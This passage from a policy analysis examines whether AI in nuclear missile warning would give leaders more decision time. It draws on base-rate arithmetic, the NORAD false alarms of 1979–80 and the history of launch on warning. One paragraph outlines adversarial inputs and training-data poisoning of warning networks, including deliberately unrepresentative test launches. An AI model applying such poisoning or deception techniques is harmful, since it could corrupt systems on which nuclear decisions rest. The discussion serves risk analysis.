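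Distrust could also use up the time saved. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, before their expectations match its performance. He calls the second stage a trust gap and compares it to the reluctance of Union generals in the American Civil War to adopt repeating and breech-loading rifles. Warning officers who distrusted an automated system would probably redo its analysis by hand, and the president would hear the result no sooner. Still, Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

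A leader could use the extra minutes to question his advisers, wait for radar data or contact the other government. He could also decide immediately because the computer's high-confidence assessment seemed conclusive. Faster software would then shorten his deliberation even though it had given him more time.

Conventional targeting is a discouraging comparison, because the time AI saved there apparently went into approving more targets. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, cites reports that an operator using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, up from 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. A president facing a missile warning has only one decision to make, so he wouldn't be under the same pressure to get through a queue, but his advisers might still press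 him to decide quickly.

The five premises also differ in what happens if they are false. If assessment was never the bottleneck, or if the staff use up the saved minutes, the president has about as much time as before. He could end up worse off if the software makes more errors, the deadline comes sooner or he defers to the machine. Suppose AI saves 90 seconds and officers spend 30 seconds checking its output, so the president gains a minute. If an adversary then deploys missiles that arrive two minutes sooner, he has a minute less than he had before the software was installed. He would lose another minute by removing it, so he could not easily give it up.

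### Better-informed minutes

Some supporters claim, more modestly, that AI could help a president use the same few minutes better. Ford, a former senior arms control official at the State Department, makes the fullest case. He believes a president facing a missile warning chooses from a fairly limited menu of prepared strikes, though he acknowledges the public knows very little about that menu. If the president wanted to spare some targets and add others, his staff might not be able to work out a new plan in time. AI could help them adapt the options and estimate each one's military effect and civilian harm.

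Ford argues that automated threat assessment should be compared with what a president has now. Experienced advisers with hours or days to work would probably serve a president better than any software, but there won't be that much time in a missile attack. Ford thinks a well-designed tool could allow more human reasoning and moral judgment than the present system does.

This version of the argument depends on accurate outputs and a president who examines them critically. It doesn't depend on faster assessment, and it could hold even if the deadline moved a little. But seven minutes, for example, wouldn't be enough for him to question in much depth the models that estimate civilian harm. Ford recognizes the danger that overwhelmed people will "essentially cede their judgment to the computer" in such conditions.

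His comparison is also incomplete because it shows only that AI could be better than doing nothing. Governments could also help a president use the available minutes better by rehearsing the procedure with him or preparing a wider range of options in advance. Those measures would be cheaper to test, and a president could do most of the learning before a crisis began.

AI might be more useful if leaders consulted it earlier. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI, including large language models, to understand how a conflict could escalate. He doesn't want it to reduce human involvement in launch decisions, where he thinks the risks probably outweigh the benefits. Staff could do this analysis well before a missile warning, when they have time to challenge the results. This resembles the kind of AI use that the Federation's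 presenters found less worrying.

### Less need to decide quickly

A leader who is confident that his forces will survive an attack has less reason to decide before it lands. Depp and Scharre count this among the benefits of AI because they think it could make second-strike forces more resilient.

Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system from the 1980s, is the best-known example of automation meant to give leaders time in this way. By most accounts, officials would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it would check for communications with the military's General Staff. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who could then fire rockets that transmitted launch codes to the missile silos.

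The Soviet Union didn't tell the United States about Perimeter because the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders rather than deter an attack, according to Horowitz and colleagues, who draw on accounts from former Soviet officers. If Soviet leaders knew that retaliation would follow even if they died, they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. The accounts conflict, and some former officials said that the Soviet Union never put such a system into service. But Russian officials described it as "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it, according to Depp and Scharre.

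Perimeter would have given Soviet leaders more time without assessing a warning any faster. It removed much of the reason to launch before impact, which matters far more for decision time than 90 seconds of analysis. But it also created a new way for war to start by accident, because an error in the system could give launch authority to relatively junior officers. Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out such a system explicitly and to respond to new threats by strengthening its second-strike forces.

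Leaders can get the same confidence in less dangerous ways. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that long-endurance drones could relay orders if an attack disabled communications satellites, and that networks could repair themselves after jamming. A 2022 article in War on the Rocks suggests that AI-assisted drones and underwater vehicles could ease states' fear of a decapitating strike, one that kills the leadership before it can respond. These ideas could well reduce pressure on leaders, but they concern forces and communications, so they aren't evidence for automated threat assessment. A government that wants its leader to be able to wait can invest in them without changing how officers assess warnings.

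AI could also undermine this confidence if it helped an adversary track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy, because the launchers could move before a strike arrived, and monitoring submarines would take a very large number of sensors, better batteries and better AI.

His main prediction is that states with secure second-strike forces will be more cautious about AI in their nuclear systems, while states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or possibly Pakistan, may be more willing to take risks with it. This complicates the optimistic argument, because leaders who fear losing their weapons feel the greatest pressure to act quickly. They would benefit most from extra time, but they are also the most likely to accept unreliable software or to use its speed to launch sooner.

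So far the argument rests more on proposals than on experience. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, which revisits their 2024 article, Scharre and Depp (2026) give intelligence analysis and planning for Iran, not nuclear warning, as their main example of recent operational use of AI.

### Software that looks for a false alarm

Sankaran proposes a different way to relieve the pressure on a president. He distinguishes the stress of having too much information and too little time from the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The existing warning system already reduces the first, but faster analysis does little about the second. He therefore wants an algorithm that would search for evidence that an apparent attack isn't happening, even when everything else suggests that it is. Engineers would train it on past false alarms, and it would draw on more than technical sensor data.

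He argues from history that individuals who offered another explanation for an alarming signal have prevented accidental nuclear war, sometimes by ignoring protocol. Petrov, one of his examples, reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. A program could check for some of the same things, such as an implausibly small attack or a missing radar track, while officers carried on with their normal assessment, so it wouldn't need to delay the briefing.

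The proposal is also attractive to a country with secure submarines. If the software mistakes a real attack for a false alarm, the country may lose its silo missiles but can still retaliate, whereas officials who mistake a false alarm for a real attack may start a nuclear war. It therefore makes sense to put extra effort into avoiding the second mistake. The proposal would appeal much less to a country whose entire arsenal might be destroyed.

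The lack of training data is a serious problem. There have been few false alarms, and they had different causes, including a training tape and sunlight, so a program might learn to recognize those faults and still miss a new one. It would also have no real attacks to compare them with. If engineers trained it only on false alarms, it could learn to label every warning false. It would then have been right about every alarm so far but would fail in a real attack, so its record couldn't show whether it could recognize one. Engineers could add simulated attacks, but the program's judgment would then depend on how realistic the simulations were. An adversary who knew how the program worked might also disguise an attack as a malfunction, perhaps by launching only a few missiles first.

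Sankaran's other example fits the proposal less well. In 1983, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots of the US Air Force chose not to raise American readiness despite signs that Soviet forces were on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. The signs were genuine. He had to judge what the Soviet Union intended, and software that looked for faulty sensors wouldn't have helped him.

A narrower form of automated assessment seems more workable. Software could compare each new warning with known faults and list the missing evidence, without estimating the probability that the attack is real. Officers could check the list quickly, and it would give the president specific questions to ask.

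Leaders might misread the result when the software found nothing wrong. Sankaran hopes his algorithm would reassure decision-makers that they were approving "a valid and justified course of action". That reassurance could make a president more willing to launch, even though the algorithm is meant to encourage restraint and may have missed a fault that nobody had seen before.

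## How far a machine's verdict can be trusted

A president who doubts a warning has to spend some of his time checking it. If he has six minutes and spends four checking, he has two left to decide what to do. Software that gave him 90 more seconds but a verdict he trusted less could easily leave him worse off. If the verdict were reliable enough not to need checking, he could spend all six minutes on the response, and the extra 90 seconds would hardly matter.

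Colonel William Odom, a military aide in the Carter White House, once had only a few minutes to consider a missile warning, without a reliable verdict on whether it was real. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre phoned to tell him that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. He said afterwards that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The warning was false; a radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

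### What an alarm is worth

Odom's call was a false alarm. The opposite error is to miss a real attack. Engineers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, because a detector sensitive enough to catch every launch also picks up other sources of heat. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two senators, called the balance "a continuing problem". Governments weigh the errors differently, and Chinese writers worry a good deal about missing an attack.

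How far to believe an alarm depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm arrived. Bayes' rule combines them. If p is the base rate, d the chance that the system detects a real attack and f the chance of a false alarm, then:

Probability that the attack is real, given an alarm = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. Suppose also that in peacetime the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million. Over 10 million days we would expect one attack and about 100 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 1%.

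In a severe crisis the daily chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000. Over 100,000 days the sensor would then detect 99 attacks and raise one false alarm, so an alarm would be about 99% likely to be real. The sensor and the signal are the same in both cases, but the political situation is different, and a missile sensor can't measure that.

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 10 billion days. If both report an attack in peacetime, it is about 99.9% likely to be real. Requiring both to report an attack would raise the share of attacks missed from 1% to about 2%.

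The result is very different if one AI model reads both sensors and a single fault in it can corrupt both readings. Suppose this fault produces a false alarm on one day in a million. That is a tenth of a single sensor's false-alarm rate, but a peacetime alarm would be only about 9% likely to be real.

| Evidence | Real in peacetime | Real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 1% | 99% |
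| Two independent sensors report an attack | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| One model reads both sensors and reports an attack | 9% | 99.9% |
| One sensor reports an attack, the other reports nothing | 0.01% | 50% |

The shared fault reduces confidence in the machine's verdict most in peacetime. To restore that confidence to 99%, engineers would have to make the fault rarer than about one day in a billion, and nobody could run a test long enough to confirm that.

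The last row of the table applies only after radar should have detected any missiles. In peacetime, officers could then dismiss the alarm with some confidence, but in a crisis the same evidence from the same equipment would leave them with even odds that the attack was real. If a state stopped waiting for radar in order to gain minutes, the first row would apply instead.

Real sensors are never fully independent, and nobody knows the true base rate, so the probabilities matter less than how much they change when one assumption is altered.

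### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American warning system raised far more false alarms in those years than the sensor in the example. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 more in the first half of 1980, at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. That is about one every four days, and none of the threats was an attack. At that rate, a peacetime alarm that officers accepted without checking would have had roughly a 1 in 3 million chance of being real.

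People filtered out almost all of these alarms. Hart and Goldwater list only four that reached a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, lists five. No alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference, the stage that would have included the president.

The best-known false alarm came on 9 November 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual account, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce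 the failure.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the NORAD false alarm to President Carter in a memo, which Odom (1979) passed on to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed a mass raid with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and silo missiles, noticed discrepancies in less than a minute.

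Brown wrote that officials had judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard.

The alarms of 1980 had a different cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Brown described the results to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

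| Date in 1980 | What the screens showed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles at SAC | The display cleared after six seconds |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles at SAC; 200, then 220 at the Pentagon | Officers ended the conference after 32 minutes |
| 6 June | 2,000 missiles at SAC; different numbers elsewhere | Officers convened a conference after two minutes, and NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the data |

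On 3 June, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft in less than two minutes, and they started their engines. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater report that they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The 32 minutes therefore overstate how long the doubt lasted, since the duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

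The command posts' confidence that an alarm was false may have been slower to reach the White House. In the memoir of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, Odom phones Brzezinski, President Carter's adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then calls back to report 2,200. Brzezinski is one minute from calling Carter when Odom phones a third time to say that other warning systems have detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association now places it on 3 June 1980. If the later date is right, Brzezinski was preparing for nuclear war over an alarm that the duty officers had doubted from the start.

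A better program for recognizing missiles would not have prevented the November 1979 alarm or the 1980 alarms. In 1979 the computers were analyzing simulated data, and in 1980 the fault was in the equipment that sent out the results after the analysis. Officers found the errors because they could compare the computers' output with the sensor readings it was supposed to summarize. If they had seen only a single fused score, they could not have made that check.

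The alarms also came in peacetime. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that low tension made people sceptical of the November warning from the start. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that officials might have been jumpier if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles or relations had been much worse.

Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war, while the GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both assessments seem fair. Nobody came close to ordering a launch, but bomber crews started their engines twice in four days because of a broken chip. SAC later told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews, accepting a slightly slower reaction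 in exchange for a better-founded one.

### Data that don't exist

Engineers have records of many launches and harmless events on which to train warning software, but none of a real attack. In the late 1980s the American warning centre received data on up to 600 launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. Officers also held 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months over natural heat sources, sensor changes and other things that posed no threat. A program could learn from these records to tell a rocket plume from a forest fire, but not to tell the start of a war from a test.

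Simulated attacks can't fully fill that gap, and the alarm of November 1979 shows one reason why. That day's data would have matched what a program trained on simulated Soviet attacks had learned to classify as an attack, and the program would probably have reported one with very high confidence. The officers had the advantage that they could ask why the satellites showed no launches.

Real inputs also change. Hart and Goldwater mention that officers held conferences whenever someone moved or reconfigured a sensor, because the change could produce unusual readings. New missiles have different heat signatures, and new satellites have their own quirks. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based software often performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee. Machine learning doesn't remove this problem, and it can make the failure harder to notice, because a program may classify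 an unfamiliar object as confidently as a familiar one.

Horowitz and colleagues describe two ways an adversary might cause such errors on purpose. An attacker can craft an input that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, and in 2019 there was no known complete defence against this. An attacker can also tamper with the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing.

Either attack would be harder against missile warning than against an image on a website, because the attacker would have to alter what a satellite sees from orbit. But a government controls its own test launches, which its rivals record and would presumably use for training, and it could deliberately make them unrepresentative of the missiles it would use in a war. It could also target the people monitoring the warnings. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers could have handled a real attack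 that followed a stretch of erroneous data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

### What a confidence score means

Buyers of warning software, including the Pentagon in its 2026 call for prototypes, want it to attach a confidence score to each alert. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the program is right, so that nine in ten of the alerts it scores at 90% turn out to be real.

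Calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives an alert a score of 99.99%, or odds of 9,999 to 1 that the alert is real. That score is correct only if attacks are as common as harmless events, as they were in training. At the peacetime base rate of 1 in 10 million, the same evidence implies about a 0.1% chance of a real attack. At the crisis rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 91%.

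A president who sees "99.99%" on a screen is unlikely to make this correction in his head. Engineers could build it in, but they would have to decide how likely war was that day, which they can't get from sensor data. No one could check the result against experience either, because every alarm so far has been false and there are no real attacks to compare with.

American warning teams use a cruder scale of no, medium or high confidence, but they consider the political situation when they assign a rating. They therefore take rough account of the base rate, without putting a number on it.

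### Could AI reduce false alarms?

Supporters of AI can reasonably reply that software can combine far more sources than an officer can, and that even weak evidence adds up. A source that detects 90% of attacks but also signals one on 10% of ordinary days would be useless alone. But if it signals an attack along with the single sensor in the example, the chance that a peacetime alarm is real rises from 1% to about 8%. If five such sources all signal an attack, the chance rises to 99.8%, provided their errors are independent. That condition is hard to meet, because sources that look separate may share a satellite, a network or a piece of processing software.

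Fusion could plausibly have cleared up two of the four alarms on Hart and Goldwater's list sooner. One was Odom's falling rocket body. The GAO found that in 1979 NORAD's computers were too limited to track most objects in orbit with its most accurate methods. A better match between the radar and the catalogue of known objects might therefore have identified the rocket body.

The other came in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine training area near the Kuril Islands. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), one of them might have landed in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Launches from there were not unusual. Software could have flagged that at once, but it could not have narrowed the possible landing area until the sensors had tracked the missile for longer.

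Whether fusion helps or hurts depends on how the software is designed. If officers keep the two-sensor rule and use the program only to flag reasons for doubt, a fault in it can't create an alarm, though it could delay or discredit a true one. If the program can declare an attack by itself, each of its faults is a new source of false alarms.

Testing could establish some of this fairly quickly. Engineers could run the program alongside the existing system, with its output hidden from the officers on duty, and compare the two. At the 1979–80 rate, a year would supply about 100 possible threats. A program that correctly dismissed 90 of them and still recognized every real launch would be useful. It would spare duty officers a lot of work and make it less likely that anyone woke the president over a false alarm, but it would not give him more time in a real attack.

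Showing that the program almost never makes a serious mistake is much harder. If it runs for n days without a false alarm, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n a day. Confirming the example's rate of one in 100,000 a day would take about 820 years without a false alarm. Replaying 50 years of archived sensor data could show only that the rate is below about one in 6,000 a day, and only if such an archive existed and engineers had kept it out of the training set.

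The rate of missed attacks looks easier to estimate. About 300 simulated attacks without a miss would support a detection rate of 99%, but only for attacks that resembled the simulations.

Testers would therefore have to look for failures as well as count them. They could feed the program corrupted data, cut off one sensor, or insert a simulated attack into the live channel, and see whether it misread the satellite and the radar together. That would give some idea of the shared failure rate, on which the 9% in the example depends. They could also hire people who know the program well to try to deceive it.

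Testers would still find mainly the faults they thought of. After an error produced false data on 3 June 1980, NORAD installed a software check to stop it from recurring. The error recurred three days later, and the check failed to stop the false data. Engineers later tested the suspect chip but could not make it fail again.

The tests would also need their own computers. NORAD officers told Senator Hart in 1979 that they had asked for a separate system for testing software, but the request had been denied for lack of funds. After the November alarm, the Air Force built one for $16 million.

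## How better missile warning led to launch on warning

Engineers can test how often warning software makes mistakes, but not how a government would use the minutes it saved. The closest evidence comes from the 1960s and 1970s, when new radars meant the United States could expect at least 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, and infrared satellites later raised that to nearly 30. By the end of 1979, the American war plan included an option to launch its silo-based missiles before Soviet warheads reached them.

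One reading of this history is discouraging for supporters of AI. Earlier warning made a faster response possible, planners adopted it, and leaders then had to decide within the minutes the sensors had gained. If governments tend to use extra time this way, they might also use up the minutes saved by AI. Declassified records support part of this reading, but planners also had other reasons to want a faster launch.

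### Fifteen minutes from the radars

The Air Force first proposed a network of missile-warning radars in June 1955, but shelved the plan because it would cost an estimated $1.3 billion. The service revived it within weeks of the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study. Hays writes that the designers initially focused on bombers, but the 1955 proposal already called for radars that could track intercontinental missiles.

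The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had three sites. Thule in Greenland began operating in late 1960 and Clear in Alaska in 1961. According to NORAD, Fylingdales in England became fully operational only in January 1964. NORAD still wanted to close gaps through which missiles could arrive at a low angle.

The largest antennas were 400 feet wide and 165 feet high, and each projected two fans of radar energy, one above the other. Computers used the readings to estimate a missile's path and, in the original plan, to predict its point of impact to within about 300 miles. With that accuracy, officers could tell that North America was under attack but could hardly tell whether the attacker was aiming at silos or cities.

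Planners estimated that a Soviet missile would take 33 to 46 minutes to arrive and that the radars would give 15 to 37 minutes of warning. They planned around the minimum of 15. Ray writes that they hoped to use this time to get fighters and bombers into the air and scattered, let civilians take cover, and begin SAC's retaliation with bombers and missiles. They also hoped that a Soviet government expecting this response would be less likely to attack. Ray doesn't mention giving the president longer to think, but he was writing for the command in charge of air defence, so his emphasis on military action is unsurprising.

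In 1958 Robert Fearey of the State Department considered whether the president could consult the British prime minister before retaliating. According to the National Security Archive, he thought there "might be time" for the two governments to discuss whether the warning was accurate if sensors detected an incoming attack, but he saw no possibility of consultation once bombs were falling.

Others saw an opportunity to launch sooner. The science adviser Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower in June 1959 that infrared sensors could give the United States time to fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them. In 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, wanted a proposed missile force to be ready to react within two to five minutes of warning. Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, asked why the force would need to react instantly if, as Norstad also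 wanted, it could survive an attack.

The main objection to launching on warning was that nobody could recall a missile. In July 1960 the Planning Board of the National Security Council doubted that the radars would be reliable enough to justify a launch on their evidence alone. The Board wanted sensors that would report nuclear explosions, so that the president could be sure the attack was real.

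Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, seems to have taken both sides on launch on warning. In November 1961 he assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference, send an order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. In *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2001) questions whether this was feasible, because crews could not launch the early Atlas missiles quickly unless they had already fuelled them. Another time, an Air Force general told McNamara that infrared satellites would make launch on warning possible. A witness recalled that McNamara was furious and said the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure enough survived.

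### Thirty minutes from the satellites

In August 1962 McNamara rejected the Air Force's plan to deploy missile warning satellites. He thought they cost too much and duplicated other warning systems, and he believed stronger silos made early warning less important.

New missiles, however, were making early warning more useful. Early liquid-fuelled missiles could take up to 15 minutes to launch, which was all the warning the radars guaranteed. Minuteman missiles used solid fuel and could launch in seconds. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that the first 20 could leave their silos within 30 seconds once on normal alert.

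By 1970, the Air Force's first Defense Support Program satellites were providing infrared warning. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace contractor, estimated that the satellites would give nearly 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack.

In the illustrative time budget, analysis, briefing and execution take 15 minutes in all, so if the radars gave only 15 minutes of warning, the president would have no time to decide. A satellite that detected the launch after one minute would leave him 14 minutes. This fits Burr's description of the radars as providing only a rudimentary capability for launch on warning, which the satellites made more robust.

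### How the option entered the war plan

In 1968 SAC's planners studied an attack in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to stop the missiles from launching. They concluded that firing on warning was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", probably because it would reduce the president's control. They thought the political objections might fade once warning systems improved and the government streamlined its decision procedures. They also wanted changes to safety rules and crew checklists so that the missiles could launch faster.

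This is the best evidence that planners saw better warning as a way to launch faster, because they described the connection themselves before the satellites were in service.

In 1969 the White House still opposed launch on warning. Senator Albert Gore Sr. and other opponents of missile defence had apparently suggested it as another way to save the silo missiles. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, prepared a reply for Henry Kissinger that called the idea "dangerous and irresponsible" because the sensors were so often wrong. Half of the initial reports from one type of radar, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere, were false. But Lynn added that the new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year, which greatly weakened his objection.

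Missile crews began preparing to launch on warning well before the option formally entered the war plan. Blair recalled practising it about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, just as the warning satellites became operational. The exact date when the United States became able to launch on warning remains classified, and the capability probably developed gradually.

Many of the officials who favoured the option to launch on warning wanted Soviet leaders to worry about it more than they wanted to use it. Harold Brown, then a member of the American arms control delegation, argued in 1971 that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. In 1975 analysts at RAND wanted the government to develop the capability without announcing it as a policy, because they thought the public would see it as dangerous. At a National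 Security Council meeting that December, Kissinger and Pentagon officials also preferred to leave the Soviet Union uncertain about American policy. The Air Force proposed a demonstration in which a satellite warning would trigger the test launch of a Minuteman from California, but the deputy defense secretary cancelled it.

In 1978 Pentagon analysts accepted that a credible launch-on-warning option could strengthen deterrence, but thought it was no substitute for better-protected missiles. The president and every possible successor would need to understand the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide very quickly.

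Brown, by then defense secretary, approved it as an interim measure. Officials expected an option for the silo missiles to be ready in 1981 or 1982, but planners put one into the war plan on 1 October 1979 under the name "launch under attack". Odom called it unwise and wanted Brown to withdraw it. He thought the warning system could not reliably show that the silos were under attack, and complained that many American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. His memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. The first big false alarm followed a few weeks later.

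During the 1980s planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine-launched missiles. SAC had persuaded Brown that silo missiles alone could not achieve the plan's objectives.

The option to launch on warning also created a demand for even more speed. In 1981 Pentagon analysts examined a scenario in which Soviet submarines attacked American command centres. Officials would have 3.5 minutes to assess the warning, decide and send the order, and no combination of systems and procedures was fast enough. The Reagan administration pushed for better command systems partly to solve this problem.

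### Three ways to spend saved minutes

An organization that gains time can use it in three ways. It can adopt a launch option that requires an earlier decision, it can add procedural steps such as a second check, or it can leave the time for deliberation. Posture absorption is the first of these: a change in launch plans uses up minutes that a leader could have spent thinking. The three are related by a simple sum:

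Extra deliberation time = minutes gained − minutes by which the deadline moves earlier − minutes of added procedure.

The table applies the same time budget to the American case. It compares a president who plans to launch the silo missiles before impact with one who waits for the first explosions, the course the Planning Board preferred in 1960.

| Sensors and plan | Detection | Briefing ends | Latest decision | Time to deliberate |
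|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radars, wait for explosions | Minute 15 | Minute 21 | After minute 30 | 9 minutes, plus any time after impact |
| Radars, launch before impact | Minute 15 | Minute 21 | Minute 21 | None |
| Satellites, wait for explosions | Minute 1 | Minute 7 | After minute 30 | 23 minutes, plus any time after impact |
| Satellites, launch before impact | Minute 1 | Minute 7 | Minute 21 | 14 minutes |

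The satellites add 14 minutes to the president's decision time under either plan. But if the government also switches from waiting for explosions to launching before impact, his time rises only from 9 minutes to 14, because the change of plan takes away at least 9 of the added minutes. If he could have counted on more than 5 minutes after the first impact to give an order under the old plan, he ends up with less time than he had before the satellites.

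The president loses decision time only if he treats the silo deadline as binding. He can let it pass, risk losing the missiles and use the full 23 minutes. Whether the time is absorbed therefore depends on how strongly the plans, the exercises and his advisers push him to decide by that deadline.

The United States also used some of its warning time on a procedure to guard against false alarms. In this time budget, the two-sensor rule can leave the president up to 8 fewer minutes to decide.

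Launch time also changed for reasons unrelated to sensors. The McDonnell Douglas analysts were surprised that crews needed 11 minutes to receive, decode and carry out an order, when they had once needed 6. The Air Force had set the longer interval so that no crew would try to launch before every crew was ready. Blair believed the figure was out of date and that crews in the early 1970s needed at most 3 minutes. If each figure was right for its time, the Air Force first added 5 minutes of coordination and later removed 8, which is more than faster analysis of a warning could save.

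Some officials expected the extra warning to help the president deliberate. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, argued in January 1971 that satellites and new radars would let a president respond "based on his assessment of the situation" instead of having to ride out the attack. For example, the president could fire 200 to 300 missiles at military targets away from cities. Perez had a point, since a president with no usable warning can't choose a response before impact. But of the options Perez listed, only launching the silo missiles had to be chosen within minutes.

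### Other reasons to launch quickly

Soviet missiles were also becoming more accurate in the 1970s, and American officials feared that the Soviet Union would put several warheads on each of its largest missiles, giving it enough warheads to destroy most of the Minuteman silos. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but he saw only three responses to vulnerable silos: an American first-strike capability, launch on warning, or moving the missiles to sea.

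In 1971 the Pentagon expected the silos to become vulnerable by the mid-1970s, while the intelligence community did not expect this until the late 1970s at the earliest. The new option entered the war plan in 1979, after the satellites had been working for most of the decade. Its timing therefore fits the growing threat to the silos at least as well as it fits the improvement in warning.

Vulnerability only partly explains launch on warning. Submarines at sea did not need to fire early to survive, yet planners later included their missiles in the option. Planners also wanted to destroy Soviet forces before they could be used against the United States or its allies. In 1964 the Air Force counted about 600 such "time-urgent" targets, mainly bomber bases and missile sites.

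This preference for speed predates the sensors. The first integrated war plan, in 1960, included an option for a preemptive strike if intelligence showed that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. In 1963 Kennedy heard an estimate that Soviet retaliation for such a strike would kill 30 million Americans, and he concluded that preemption was not possible. Burr describes launch on warning as a position just short of preemption. On this view, better sensors may have made some planners more patient, because they could wait until an attack had started instead of guessing whether one was coming.

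It is hard to say what the planners would have done without the sensors. They might have relied more on preemption, which would have been worse. Or they might have built more silos and submarines, as McNamara's outburst implied, or waited for confirmed explosions, as the Planning Board wanted. Either of the last two plans would probably have given a president more time than launch on warning, but he would have risked losing more missiles.

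The Soviet Union offers a rough parallel, though the documentary record is thin. In the late 1960s and early 1970s its defence officials considered launch on warning, but senior leaders thought their warning systems were too poor to justify it. Waiting until after an attack also gave leaders time to decide how to retaliate. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans once the sensors improved. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, disputes that the Soviet Union ever had a launch-on-warning posture. He believes its missiles could survive a nuclear strike and launch within about three minutes. If so, Soviet leaders had less reason to act on a warning alone.

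Launch on warning required more than missile warning. The formal American option came 19 years after the first BMEWS radar. It also depended on missiles that could launch quickly, fear that the silos would not survive, and officials willing to accept the risk of a false alarm.

No leader is known to have launched on warning, and no American president has had to decide whether to, so posture absorption has not yet reduced the time a president had for a real launch decision. So far it has changed what planners prepare for and what a president would face if a warning reached him.

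### What the same warning did for bombers

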